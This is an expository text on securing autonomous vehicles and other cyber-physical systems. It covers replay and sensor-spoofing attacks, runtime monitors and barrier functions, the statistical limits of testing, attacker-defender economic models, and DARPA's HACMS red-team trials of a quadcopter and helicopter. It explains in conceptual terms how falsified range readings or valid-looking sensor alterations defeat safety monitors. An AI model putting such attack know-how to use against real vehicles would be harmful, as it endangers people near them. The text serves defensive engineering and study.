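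In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the controller while disturbing the process. The readings look normal because they came from the real machine. The standard defense is to add a small random signal to the control commands. For example, a pump might speed up and slow down slightly in a pattern the attacker doesn't know. The controller can then detect recorded flow readings because they follow an old pattern, or none, instead of the current one.

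Test signals detect replay attacks, but Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that they don't help against attacks that would be undetectable without them. In a linear system, the effects of the test signal and the attack add up. An attacker who alters the genuine readings by the right amount, instead of replacing them, therefore leaves the response to the test signal intact, and doesn't need to know the signal to do so.

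Test signals are still useful because they defend against replay attacks, which need little more than a recording. Attackers can still alter live readings, but doing so convincingly takes an accurate model of the plant. The signals also disturb the process slightly all the time, which operators may not welcome.

Another possible defence is to change the machine's behaviour instead of only its inputs. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) develops a detector that uses auxiliary systems, which are extra dynamics connected to the plant. The theorem about test signals does not rule this out, because it applies to signals added to a system whose equations stay the same. But an attacker who learned the new equations could presumably analyse the enlarged system in the same way as the original.

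### Overriding unsafe commands

A different approach is to check each command's physical effect. In the Simplex architecture, which goes back to work by Seto, Sha and others, an untrusted controller normally runs the machine. A runtime monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a simple, verified fallback controller before recovery becomes impossible. The fallback controller can then bring the machine to safety.

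Engineers only have to verify the fallback controller and the rule for switching to it, so the main controller can be a learned model that nobody knows how to verify. These monitors block dangerous commands regardless of their source, so they could also stop some valid commands that would cause harm.

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold adds four metres, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is at least 44 metres away. At 30 metres the car has not hit the obstacle, but it can no longer stop in time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, considers it a common error to confuse states that are currently safe with states from which the fallback can recover.

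A control barrier function does a similar job without a sudden switch. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive where there is room to spare and zero at the boundary. For a car at distance d from the obstacle and speed v, one could use

h = d − v²/10 − 0.2v

which is zero at 44 metres and 20 m/s. A filter changes the driver's or computer's command only as much as it must to keep the rate of change of h at or above −αh, where α is a positive constant. Far from the obstacle, h is large and the filter allows almost anything. As h approaches zero, the filter restricts how fast it may fall, and at zero it does not let h fall at all. If the car starts with h positive and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

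The guarantee holds only if some available command satisfies the condition at every moment. If the road is icy and the car can only brake at 2 m/s², the formula above is wrong and the filter will act too late. Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker braking, but the car must then keep a longer distance all the time.

### When the monitor's own reading is false

Suppose an attacker makes the range sensor read 15 metres too high. The monitor acts when the reading falls to 44 metres, but the obstacle is then only 29 metres away. The car covers four metres during the delay, which leaves 25 for braking. Although the monitor and the brakes both work as designed, the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

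The impact speed would be the same if the car had started at 30 m/s, because the false reading removes the last 15 metres of braking, over which the car would have lost its last 12 m/s.

In *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues warn that attacks making distances appear longer are particularly dangerous for collision avoidance. Encryption cannot stop these attacks, so they favour radio systems that time a signal's trip to another vehicle and back and also check the signal itself. Such systems need equipment at both ends, so they can keep a car from hitting a similarly equipped car but not a fallen tree.

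The designer could also add 15 metres to the braking distance. This works if no attacker can add more than 15 metres to the sensor's reading, which may be true for a particular sensor but does not follow from the car's equations.

Al-Eryani applies the theorem about attacked sensors to a monitor that may take over only once the machine has left a permitted region. In a linear model without noise, the monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. The "only if" half also requires that the attacker can drive the machine into the states that the sensors fail to reveal. For example, a car with three independent range sensors can tolerate one false reading, while a car with one sensor can tolerate none. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its tests simulate mobile phone networks, not vehicles.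 But half of the argument follows directly from the established theorem, and the other half is the familiar point that two states can fit the same readings.

Al-Eryani also found that a monitor often doesn't need the whole state, only enough information to tell whether the machine is near danger. The drone with two altimeters and three vertical-speed sensors could not correct even one false altimeter. But if the safety limit concerns vertical speed alone, any one accurate sensor is enough, so the drone can tolerate two false ones. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, setting the limit on total load instead of on each cell's load raised the number of tolerable false channels from one to three.

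Putting a few sensors out of the attacker's reach can help even more. If these protected sensors alone are enough to determine what matters for safety, the system can tolerate false readings from all the others at once. With three protected counters, the simulated network could tolerate six false channels instead of two.

The calculated number of attacks a system can tolerate is sensitive to small errors. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to recorded data, an error of less than one per cent changed this number by a factor of three. A system may also pass the test for observability by a margin too small to be useful in practice. A claim that a machine tolerates false readings from two sensors should therefore include the margin.

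When a monitor has too few trustworthy sensors, its one safe option is to check every state that fits the readings and hand control to a fallback if any of them is dangerous. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single estimate chosen by the attacker let the load deviate to almost 53 times the safe limit, while one that checked every possible state kept it to 58 per cent of the limit. But an attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, so this approach is only worthwhile when the fallback is itself safe. For a network, the fallback means worse service, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false reading may cause the collision that the monitor was meant to prevent.

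Attacks on actuators are even harder to defend against than attacks on sensors, because they change the system's motion and not just the readings. Even with a perfect estimate of the state, a monitor cannot stop a vehicle if its brake commands never reach the brakes. Ballotta and colleagues describe the research on actuator attacks as fairly limited, although it does include conditions for recovering the state when both sensors and actuators are under attack.

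### Safeguards that do not depend on software

A relief valve needs no sensor reading or command, because only a spring holds it shut against the pressure in the vessel. An attacker who controls every computer in the plant cannot change the strength of that spring. Some turbines have a similar mechanical speed limiter, in which a weight on the shaft moves outwards when the shaft turns too fast and trips a valve that cuts off the steam.

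Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, promotes this approach, which it calls cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start from unacceptable consequences, such as a burst pipe, and look for changes to the physical process that would prevent them whatever the software does. They might choose a pump too weak to burst the pipe, or store less of a dangerous chemical on the site. Such changes cost much less during design than in a finished plant. Programmable safety controllers do not give the same assurance, because attackers have tampered with them in at least one plant.

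Physical safeguards also depend on assumptions. A relief valve must be large enough for the fastest possible inflow, but its designers may have considered only accidents. An attacker who opens several supply valves at once could exceed its capacity. Corrosion can also jam the valve, so someone has to inspect it.

A physical limit can be useless if the software adapts to it by braking later. Suppose a mechanical limiter holds the car in the braking example to 15 m/s. If the monitor recalculates the stopping distance for this speed, it will trigger braking at a reading of 25.5 metres, and with the same false range the car will still hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. If the monitor keeps triggering braking at a reading of 44 metres, the car will stop with 3.5 metres to spare.

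Many functions of autonomous machines have no physical safeguard. A relief valve works because too much pressure is always dangerous and releasing it makes the vessel safe. Turning left, however, is dangerous only if something is there, which a spring or weight can't detect. Nor can a mechanical device choose a landing place or determine whether a shape on the road is a child or a shadow. A quadcopter also has no safe state to fall back on in the air, because it stays up only while a computer keeps adjusting its motors. A parachute can soften the fall if the drone is high enough, but it can't control where the drone lands.

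## What testing can show, and models of defence against attackers who adapt

Where a drone has neither a physical safeguard nor a proof, its makers have to rely on tests. A clean test result is better evidence of safety in ordinary use, where inputs arrive more or less at random, than against an attacker, who looks for an input that will make the attack succeed.

### What a clean run of tests shows

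Suppose the drone's radio program fails on some fraction p of the messages it meets in ordinary use. Testers pick n messages at random from that ordinary use and send them. If the tests are independent, the chance that the program handles every message correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time, and the borderline value satisfies

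(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After three million tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on at most one ordinary message in a million.

Designers of life-critical systems often want a rate closer to one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand drones flying day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software in the meantime would cast doubt on the hours already flown. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether other evidence, such as redundancy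 or a record of good engineering practice, could close the gap. They thought combining the evidence helped, but not enough. Looking back 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they described how each kind of argument reaches its limits as the requirements become stricter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, even though it warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

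All of this applies only to accidental failures. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for messages that arrive the way the testers' messages did, but an attacker chooses messages to cause a failure. If each message has an eight-byte field and the program crashes on exactly one of the 18 billion billion possible values, three million random tests will almost certainly miss it. The bound of at most one failure in a million messages will still be true of ordinary traffic, but an attacker who reads the code and works out the value can crash the drone every time. Testing every value would find the crash, but at a million tests a second it would take about 585,000 years. Bertolino and Strigini write in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing procedure short of an exhaustive one can prove that a program has no faults.

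Red teams and most modern fuzzers look where failures seem likely, so they usually find more flaws per hour than random sampling would. But when they find none, the 3/n statistical bound doesn't apply, because nobody knows how their choice of inputs relates to the next attacker's.

### Claims that no observation can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a successful attack shows that something is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later. More testing would not remove this problem. Herley reports using a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. This doesn't show that the password is safe, nor does it disprove a prediction that somebody will eventually guess it.

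Herley mainly criticises claims that a security measure is necessary. Refuting "you are not secure without X" would require finding a system that is secure without X, and no observation can show that a system is secure. An attack that succeeds despite X, however, would refute the claim that X is sufficient. Herley thinks this explains why lists of security precautions grow, since new attacks give reasons to add defences but no observation could give a reason to drop one.

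Both schools make claims of the kind Herley criticises, such as "no drone is secure without a memory-safe language" and "no drone is secure without a standing red team". Neither claim can be refuted, but acting on one may waste more money than acting on the other if the claim is wrong. Herley points out that formal verification costs more at the start than afterwards, so a needless proof wastes money mostly once, whereas a needless measure with recurring costs wastes it every year. Repairing seL4's proofs after each change narrows this difference but does not remove it.

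Supporters of proof can reply that a theorem with stated assumptions can be refuted, and Herley largely agrees. Such a theorem claims that a design is sufficient against a certain kind of attack, so if an attack of that kind succeeds, some assumption was false. Something close to this happened to CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a proof that its translation is correct. *The HACMS program* recounts how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, although every other compiler in the study had bugs in that part. The developers later repaired and verified the front end.

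*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes this as the normal way for security claims to improve. It bases this on Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories change as people refute them, and Imre Lakatos's similar account of mathematics.

A Rowhammer attack bypasses a proof about software without refuting it, and the same can happen in cryptography. DFC, a candidate for the US encryption standard in the 1990s, came with a proof of security against some forms of attack. *Status Report on the First Round*, which covers the contest for that standard, describes attacks outside the proof's model that worked on reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers conceded that such a cipher also has to be secure on other grounds, but maintained that the proof added something.

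Herley also distinguishes between two kinds of assumption, which limits the reply. An assumption that attackers cannot do something, such as guess a key, fails visibly when an attacker does it. An assumption that attackers can do something has no such test. If the drone's designers assume that attackers will take over the camera software, and nobody does in 25 years, they still haven't learned that isolating it was unnecessary. Nor can the theorem establish that the drone needed isolation, since it shows only that isolation is enough to protect against a compromised camera.

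Measures that matter only when something else has failed are hard to evaluate. Herley compares them to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. As a partial remedy, he suggests that whoever recommends a measure should state the conditions under which it ought to make an observable difference, so that people can create those conditions and check. For example, the helicopter's red team began one trial with full control of the camera's virtual machine, which tested the isolation without waiting for a real break-in.

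### A race to find the same flaws

Herley's asymmetry is in the evidence. There is another in the amount of work. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each of which took a billion hours of testing on average to turn up. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A government defender with ten million hours a year finds thousands, but probably not that one. (Anderson credits the defender with 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. His own rates imply 10,000 and 1 per cent, which makes his point stronger.)

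As a smaller example, suppose the drone's software has 1,000 flaws, each of which takes a million hours of search on average to find. If the search for a flaw succeeds at a constant rate, the chance that the flaw remains unfound after t million hours is e⁻ᵗ. After the defender has searched for 200,000 hours, that chance is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, so the defender has found and patched about 181 flaws and 819 remain.

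Suppose an attacker then searches for 2,000 hours, a hundredth of the defender's effort. The attacker will find on average 819 × 0.002, or about 1.6, of the remaining flaws. The chance of finding none is about e^(−1.6), or 20 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is 80 per cent. If the defender had not searched at all, that chance would have been 86 per cent. The defender's search lowered it by only six percentage points, because the attacker can use any flaw and the defender must have found that same flaw to stop the attack.

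Anderson noted that even if only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, an attacker could compensate with 100 helpers. He thought it more promising to look for a single change that might fix many flaws at once, such as a new compiler that removes every stack overflow, a common form of buffer overflow. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. He doubted that the makers of big software platforms would do this, because it would make work harder for the application developers they need to attract.

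The same formula gives the effect of such changes on the drone.

| Flaws at the start | Defender's search | Attacker's chance of an unpatched flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 86% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 80% |
| 500, because design removed half | 200,000 hours | 56% |
| 100, because design removed 90% | 200,000 hours | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million hours | 15% |

Removing 90 per cent of the flaws by design achieves as much as 2.3 million extra hours of searching, which is more than 1,100 years of full-time work for one person. It also doesn't require anyone to find the flaws first. But the 90 per cent is an assumption, and it is high for a drone, because changing the programming language would not fix missing authentication or sensors that can be deceived.

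The constant rate of search is also an assumption, though an experiment gives it slight support. *Conference Report*, on a 1996 meeting about computer assurance, summarises a talk from Chalmers University in Sweden, where researchers had students break into a computer system and recorded how long it took. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the rate were constant, with a mean of four hours. We can infer little from this about experts who need a year.

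The result also depends on how fast both sides find flaws. If automated tools, including AI, let both sides find each flaw ten times faster, the attacker's chance would rise to 93 per cent. If the tools made them a hundred times faster, the chance would drop almost to zero, because the defender would have found nearly every flaw first. This assumes a fixed stock of flaws, and whether real flaws run out has to be checked against the records of deployed software.

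### When some flaws are easier to find

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Anderson mentions only that the full statistics involve sums of exponentials, in effect one term for each level of difficulty. As an example with two levels, suppose 90 of the drone's flaws take an average of 100,000 hours each to find and the other 910 take ten million each. With no defender, the attacker's chance is still 86 per cent.

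This time the defender finds only about 96 flaws in 200,000 hours, roughly half as many as before. Yet the attacker's chance falls to 34 per cent instead of 80, because the defender has found 78 of the 90 easy flaws, which the attacker was also likely to find. The number of flaws a testing programme fixes is therefore a poor measure of how much safer it has made the system.

Testing then becomes much less productive. About a million hours of testing bring the attacker's chance down to 15 per cent, with nearly all the remaining risk coming from hard flaws. Halving that chance again takes about seven million more hours. Designing out nine-tenths of both kinds of flaw, combined with the original 200,000 hours of testing, would bring the attacker's chance down to about 4 per cent.

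These figures depend on the attacker and defender finding the same flaws easy to discover. If the attacker instead uses a method the defender hasn't thought of, such as radio equipment when the defender only reads code, and the flaws each finds easy are unrelated, then the 96 repairs are scattered at random among the attacker's targets and the attacker's chance goes back up to 83 per cent. This is a good argument for red teams that work as real attackers do, but also a reason to be cautious about their findings, because a red team can imitate only the methods it knows.

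### Learning from attacks

A defender who doesn't know where attackers will look could wait and respond to their attacks. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved that under certain conditions this works nearly as well as planning ahead.

In this model, a system is a network of states joined by the steps an attacker can take, for example from the radio link to the mission computer and from there to the flight computer. The attacker gains a reward for reaching a state. The defender divides a budget B among the steps, and spending d(e) on step e adds d(e)/w(e) to the attacker's cost of taking it, where w(e) is larger for steps that are harder to defend. In each round, the defender commits to a division of the budget, the attacker chooses a path knowing that division, and the defender then learns which path the attacker chose.

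The defender's rule is to shift money gradually towards the steps that attackers have used. It takes account of all past attacks, to avoid overreacting to the latest, and spends nothing on steps that nobody has attacked. Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed division of the same budget, which a planner could choose with complete knowledge of the system. Over T rounds in a network of E steps, the attacker's average profit against the learner exceeds the average against the planner by at most about

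B√(ln E / 2T)

plus a smaller term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With 100 steps, each with w = 1, and 1,000 attacks, the whole bound is about 5 per cent of the budget. After ten attacks it is larger than the budget itself and guarantees nothing.

The learner can also do better than a planner who knows less. Suppose there are 100 equally exposed targets and only one is worth anything to the attacker. A planner who doesn't know which one it is will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker will earn 100 times the return that a fully informed planner would have allowed. The learner finds out which target matters from the attacks.

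However, the theorem doesn't compare reaction with designing out. "Proactive" here means dividing a budget in advance, and in the model spending makes a route more expensive to attack but never closes it completely. Barth and colleagues chose this deliberately, to represent a security manager who can never fully protect anything, and the result is useful for such a manager. A drone designer has options that the model leaves out, such as rewriting the radio program in a language that removes the step from the network altogether.

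### Waiting for the weakest link

The iterated weakest link model, which Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore proposed in 2009, gives an economic reason for waiting. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open. The attacker knows what each attack would cost, but the defender has only estimates. When those estimates are poor, the defender can do better by leaving some threats open at first, because the attack shows which one is worth paying to block.

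A hypothetical company's drones have ten ways in, only one of them cheap enough to interest attackers. Blocking each one costs $10,000 a year, and a successful attack costs the company $200,000. Attackers try once a month. If the company blocks all ten for ten years, it pays $1 million. If it waits for the first attack and immediately blocks the one used, it pays $200,000 for the attack and about $100,000 for the protection. Waiting is cheaper as long as a successful attack costs the company less than about $900,000.

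Better knowledge reduces the value of waiting. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to include secure engineering before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. If a design review narrowed the company's ten candidates to two, blocking both would cost $200,000 over the ten years. This would be better than waiting if the review cost less than $100,000.

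### Fatal losses, slow patches and whole fleets

Barth and colleagues say their result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move money from one defence to another without penalty. Reaction is unsuited to catastrophic attacks, they say, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. For a drone company, an attack that crashed a drone into a crowd would be catastrophic.

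The way these models measure success makes this worse for physical machines. Their theorems limit the attacker's profit or return, on the reasoning that a discouraged criminal will go elsewhere, but leave out the defender's loss. A thief might earn a few hundred dollars from a drone that injures someone when it comes down, and a saboteur may not care about money at all.

The theorem can be extended to cover slow patches, but the delay can be expensive for the company. In the model, the defender's response takes effect in the next round. If it takes six rounds, the defender can treat the sequence as six interleaved games, each with a sixth as many rounds, and apply the theorem to each. In the example with 100 steps and 1,000 attacks, the bound rises from about 5 per cent of the budget to about 15 per cent. The guarantee about the long-run average therefore still holds, but only over a very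 long run. In the weakest-link example, a six-month delay with monthly attacks means six successful attacks and a bill of about $1.3 million, which is more than the cost of blocking everything from the start. The company could ground its drones until the patch arrives, but it would lose six months of deliveries.

Moving the budget may be impossible in any case. A manager can switch a tester from the radio to the camera in a day, but adding a second altimeter to every drone already sold would require a recall.

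In both models, the case for waiting depends on early attacks informing the defence against later ones, so it does not apply when an attacker hits a whole fleet at once. If 500 drones run the same software and someone uses one flaw against all of them in an evening, the company loses $100 million before it can respond. But if the attacker has to take the drones one at a time, reacting works better with a fleet, because the company can use what it learns from the first loss to protect the other 499.

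Designers have some influence over which of these happens. They can give each drone its own key, so that a thief who steals one drone controls only that one, and they can limit how many drones accept new orders at once. They can also vary the software or sensors across the fleet. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018), a study of insurance, extends the weakest-link model to the many firms that one insurer covers. One of its strategies similarly keeps the firms' defences different on purpose, while sharing what the insurer learns from claims. For a drone company, such variety means having several versions to test and patch, each of which may have flaws that the others lack.

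## Red-team trials of vehicles rebuilt for security

Between 2012 and 2017, a red team in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme attacked a quadcopter, a full-sized helicopter and several ground vehicles, both before and after engineers rebuilt the vehicles' software. Because the same team attacked each time, the programme can be treated as an experiment, though it had no control group.

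### The rules and the baseline

Draper Laboratory led the red team. A penetration-testing company, Assured Information Security, carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University improved a tool that searches models of programs for flaws. According to the team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers began with manuals and design documents and guessed where the developers had run short of time or made concessions. They then took the software apart and wrote a test for each suspected weakness.

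*The HACMS program*, by three of DARPA's programme managers, describes the attacker model. The attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. The managers concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. They also assumed the hardware was correct.

The red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take control of the aircraft. The managers were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably worried more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

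The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly itself or carry pilots. *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, says that Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could break into it. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. The attackers could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

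### Rebuilding in stages

The programme had three 18-month phases, and the red team assessed the vehicles again at the end of each. In the first phase, the engineers gave the quadcopter a more powerful processor and a real-time operating system, and rewrote its flight control and radio software in the memory-safe language Ivory. The rebuilt quadcopter could do slightly less than the original. For example, only about 80 per cent of its satellite waypoint navigation worked by then.

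The helicopter already had a large body of working software, so Boeing's engineers changed it gradually. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how they first moved all of the mission computer's existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel. This added no security, because an attacker who broke into any part of the software could still reach the rest. They then split the software among several virtual machines connected by narrow channels. Finally, they replaced the ground-station software with new components that ran directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its own virtual machine.

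In the third phase, they also rewrote parts of the flight computer's software and added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, with some help from the researchers who developed the tools. That makes the result more useful to other manufacturers, because few of them employ specialists in proof.

### Attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

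| Trial | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, end of first phase | Six weeks, all code and documents, radio access | They found no way in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter, end of second phase | The same, then full control of the camera's virtual machine | They could not get out of the virtual machine |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems failed, but the flight was unaffected |
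| Quadcopter at DEF CON, August 2021 | An open invitation at a hackers' convention | Nobody got in |

The second trial is the most informative about isolation because the engineers let the red team start inside the camera's virtual machine. In one test, the red team attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but every function needed for flight kept working.

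In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around the nearby hills. A safety pilot sat on board without touching the controls, though DARPA mentions two test pilots. A virus on a USB stick tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera, while malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack succeeded.

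The flight showed that DARPA was confident enough to put people on board, but it probably provided little evidence of security beyond the six-week trials, because the attackers carried out attacks they had already planned. In the trials, they could spend weeks looking for new ones.

The DEF CON challenge addressed a different limitation, that a single red team knows only its own methods. DARPA brought the quadcopter to the convention in Las Vegas on 6 August 2021. Air Force Magazine reported that DARPA had never before invited all comers to attack it, and that none succeeded, according to the programme manager Ray Richards. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced on the project's mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". But a convention lasts only a few days, and few visitors can have known the aircraft as well as the original red team did.

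### What the red team did find

The final report concludes that the rebuilt vehicles are "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in hardened systems already in service. In the last phase, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed. Cofer and colleagues quote this passage and add that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft.

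The same report says that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles, some of them because the specifications did not match what people wanted. On one of the aircraft, the red team found a way to violate the geofence. Draper Laboratory doesn't name the aircraft, but both aircraft had geofences built with formal methods, and DARPA's managers say that the helicopter's was proved correct. Such a proof shows only that the software enforces the boundary as specified. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down.

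The results were worse for communications, where the red team found a critical vulnerability in the rebuilt vehicles corresponding to nearly every critical weakness in the originals. Draper Laboratory does not blame the tools, since the programme had decided early on that much of communications security was out of scope. But the finding is hard to reconcile with Cofer and colleagues' statement about the aircraft, unless the flaws were all in ground vehicles or in parts that the engineers had not rebuilt. The vulnerabilities also matter for the proofs, because the design relies on the cryptographic component to reject false commands.

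Other vulnerabilities arose because engineers believed a tool guaranteed more than it did and built something insecure as a result.

The red team also found flaws. An early version of the quadcopter's communication software was open to a replay attack that used recorded messages rather than sensor readings. The software was memory-safe because it was written in Ivory, but that does not stop a program from accepting an old message. A person noticed the problem while preparing a formal model of the software, and the team then showed that its automated tools could find it too.

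After each assessment, the red team gave its findings to the engineers, who removed many of the vulnerabilities before the next assessment. The programme was meant to end "patch and pray", but it also went through several rounds of attack and repair. These took place before anyone depended on the vehicles, so repairs did not require a recall or a grounded fleet. The trials support both designing out vulnerabilities and testing for them during development, but they provide little evidence of how much testing such a vehicle would need over 25 years of service.

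### How much of the helicopter was verified

The evidence for the helicopter's software varied a great deal from one part to another.

| Part | Evidence that it works as intended |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel on the mission computer | Proof that the code meets its specification |
| Geofence, and the software that detects when the aircraft is on the ground | Proof of correct function, according to DARPA's managers |
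| Communications, cryptography and mission management | A memory-safe language, without a proof of correct behaviour |
| Network component | Ordinary C, written carefully |
| Camera software and its copy of Linux | None, but confined to a virtual machine |
| Flight computer | A commercial operating system without a proof; some of the control software in Ivory |
| The whole system | An informal argument from the properties of the parts |

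The weaker parts do not automatically make the helicopter insecure. An attacker who took over the network component, for example, could insert or alter packets, but the encryption should prevent them from forging a command. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which checks that data before using it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on software that nobody had proved correct.

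Popular accounts have often dropped these qualifications. Big Think introduced an interview with Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, by saying that there is now something hackers can't hack. Fisher said only that the system was "much harder to hack into".

DARPA's case study says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. This claim is too strong, because in 2018 the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines still lacked proofs of the isolation theorems. The case study also says nobody has yet hacked the system. This is weak evidence that the helicopter is secure, because only researchers with ties to the manufacturer could get access to it during the programme. It is somewhat stronger evidence for the quadcopter, because anyone can download its code.

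### What six weeks without a break-in are worth

A red team may fail because a system is secure or because the team is not good enough. This team had exploited memory problems in the original helicopter within an hour, so it knew how to find them. In the rebuilt vehicles it found flaws in specifications and communications, which a careless team would probably have missed, but none in memory handling or isolation. This suggests that the proofs and the safe language removed the kinds of flaw they were meant to remove, although communications flaws may have been easier to find.

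The improvement that a six-week trial can show depends on how quickly the team finds flaws. Assuming the red team worked 40 hours a week and would find a way in at a constant average rate, the reasoning behind the rule of three applies. With 95 per cent confidence, 240 hours without a break-in rule out any rate faster than one every 80 hours. Even one break-in every 80 hours would be a large improvement on a helicopter that was broken into within an hour.

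But if the true rate were one successful attack every 800 hours, the red team would have a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing in six weeks. An equally skilled team working for a year (2,000 hours) would have a 92 per cent chance of getting in. The trials are therefore good evidence that the vehicles can resist attackers who have a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that they can resist a government that can keep a team on the problem for years.

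HACMS had no control group, so the improvement in security is evidence for the whole package of changes more than for any one of them. The engineers added proofs, but they also authenticated the radio link, divided the software into compartments and fixed flaws that the red team had reported. Authentication alone might have stopped the original attack on the quadcopter. Measuring what the proofs contributed would have required a second group of engineers to rebuild the same aircraft with ordinary tools and a similar budget, and the red team to attack both versions.

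### Later tests

HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct. Another DARPA programme, SSITH, developed processors meant to block whole classes of software attack. In 2020 DARPA ran a bug bounty called FETT, which paid outside researchers for any vulnerabilities they found in prototypes of these processors. The researchers found some, including serious ones.

In 2024 the US Army tested formal methods on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The test was part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme that develops ways to repair software whose source code is no longer available. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that a red team that had hacked the vehicle still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. It does not say how long the attackers had or what they tried, so the test adds little to the evidence from HACMS beyond another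 kind of vehicle.

Mills and colleagues also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they do not explain how DARPA arrived at it. HACMS gives some reason to doubt the estimate, because critical communications flaws survived even in vehicles that specialists had helped to rebuild. Mills is the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, and the article argues for wider adoption of formal methods, though it concedes that they are "not a silver bullet".

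Two newer DARPA efforts may produce better figures. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a programme of projects on military equipment already in use, each lasting about 24 months. These projects will assess how resilient the software becomes and how much time, money and expertise the tools require. The document also describes a planned Accelerator for smaller, 18-month projects. In each of these, a red team will assess a system, engineers will apply the tools, and a second assessment will measure the effect and the work involved.

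The first Capstone system is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced the choice in June 2025, so a 24-month project would end around mid-2027. The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so other aircraft may be harder. The cost figures could matter as much as the security results. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to shorten this by checking more of the software during development.

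### Commands that are valid but harmful

The HACMS requirements conceded that an attacker can always jam the radio link and that any command from an authorised user is legitimate.

The first concession lets attackers choose when the aircraft switches to its preset behaviour for a lost link. If a delivery drone is set to land at once, a thief with a jammer could bring it down in a quiet street and take the parcel. If it is set to fly home, the thief gets nothing but can still stop deliveries to the neighbourhood. The designers can at least choose which of these losses to accept.

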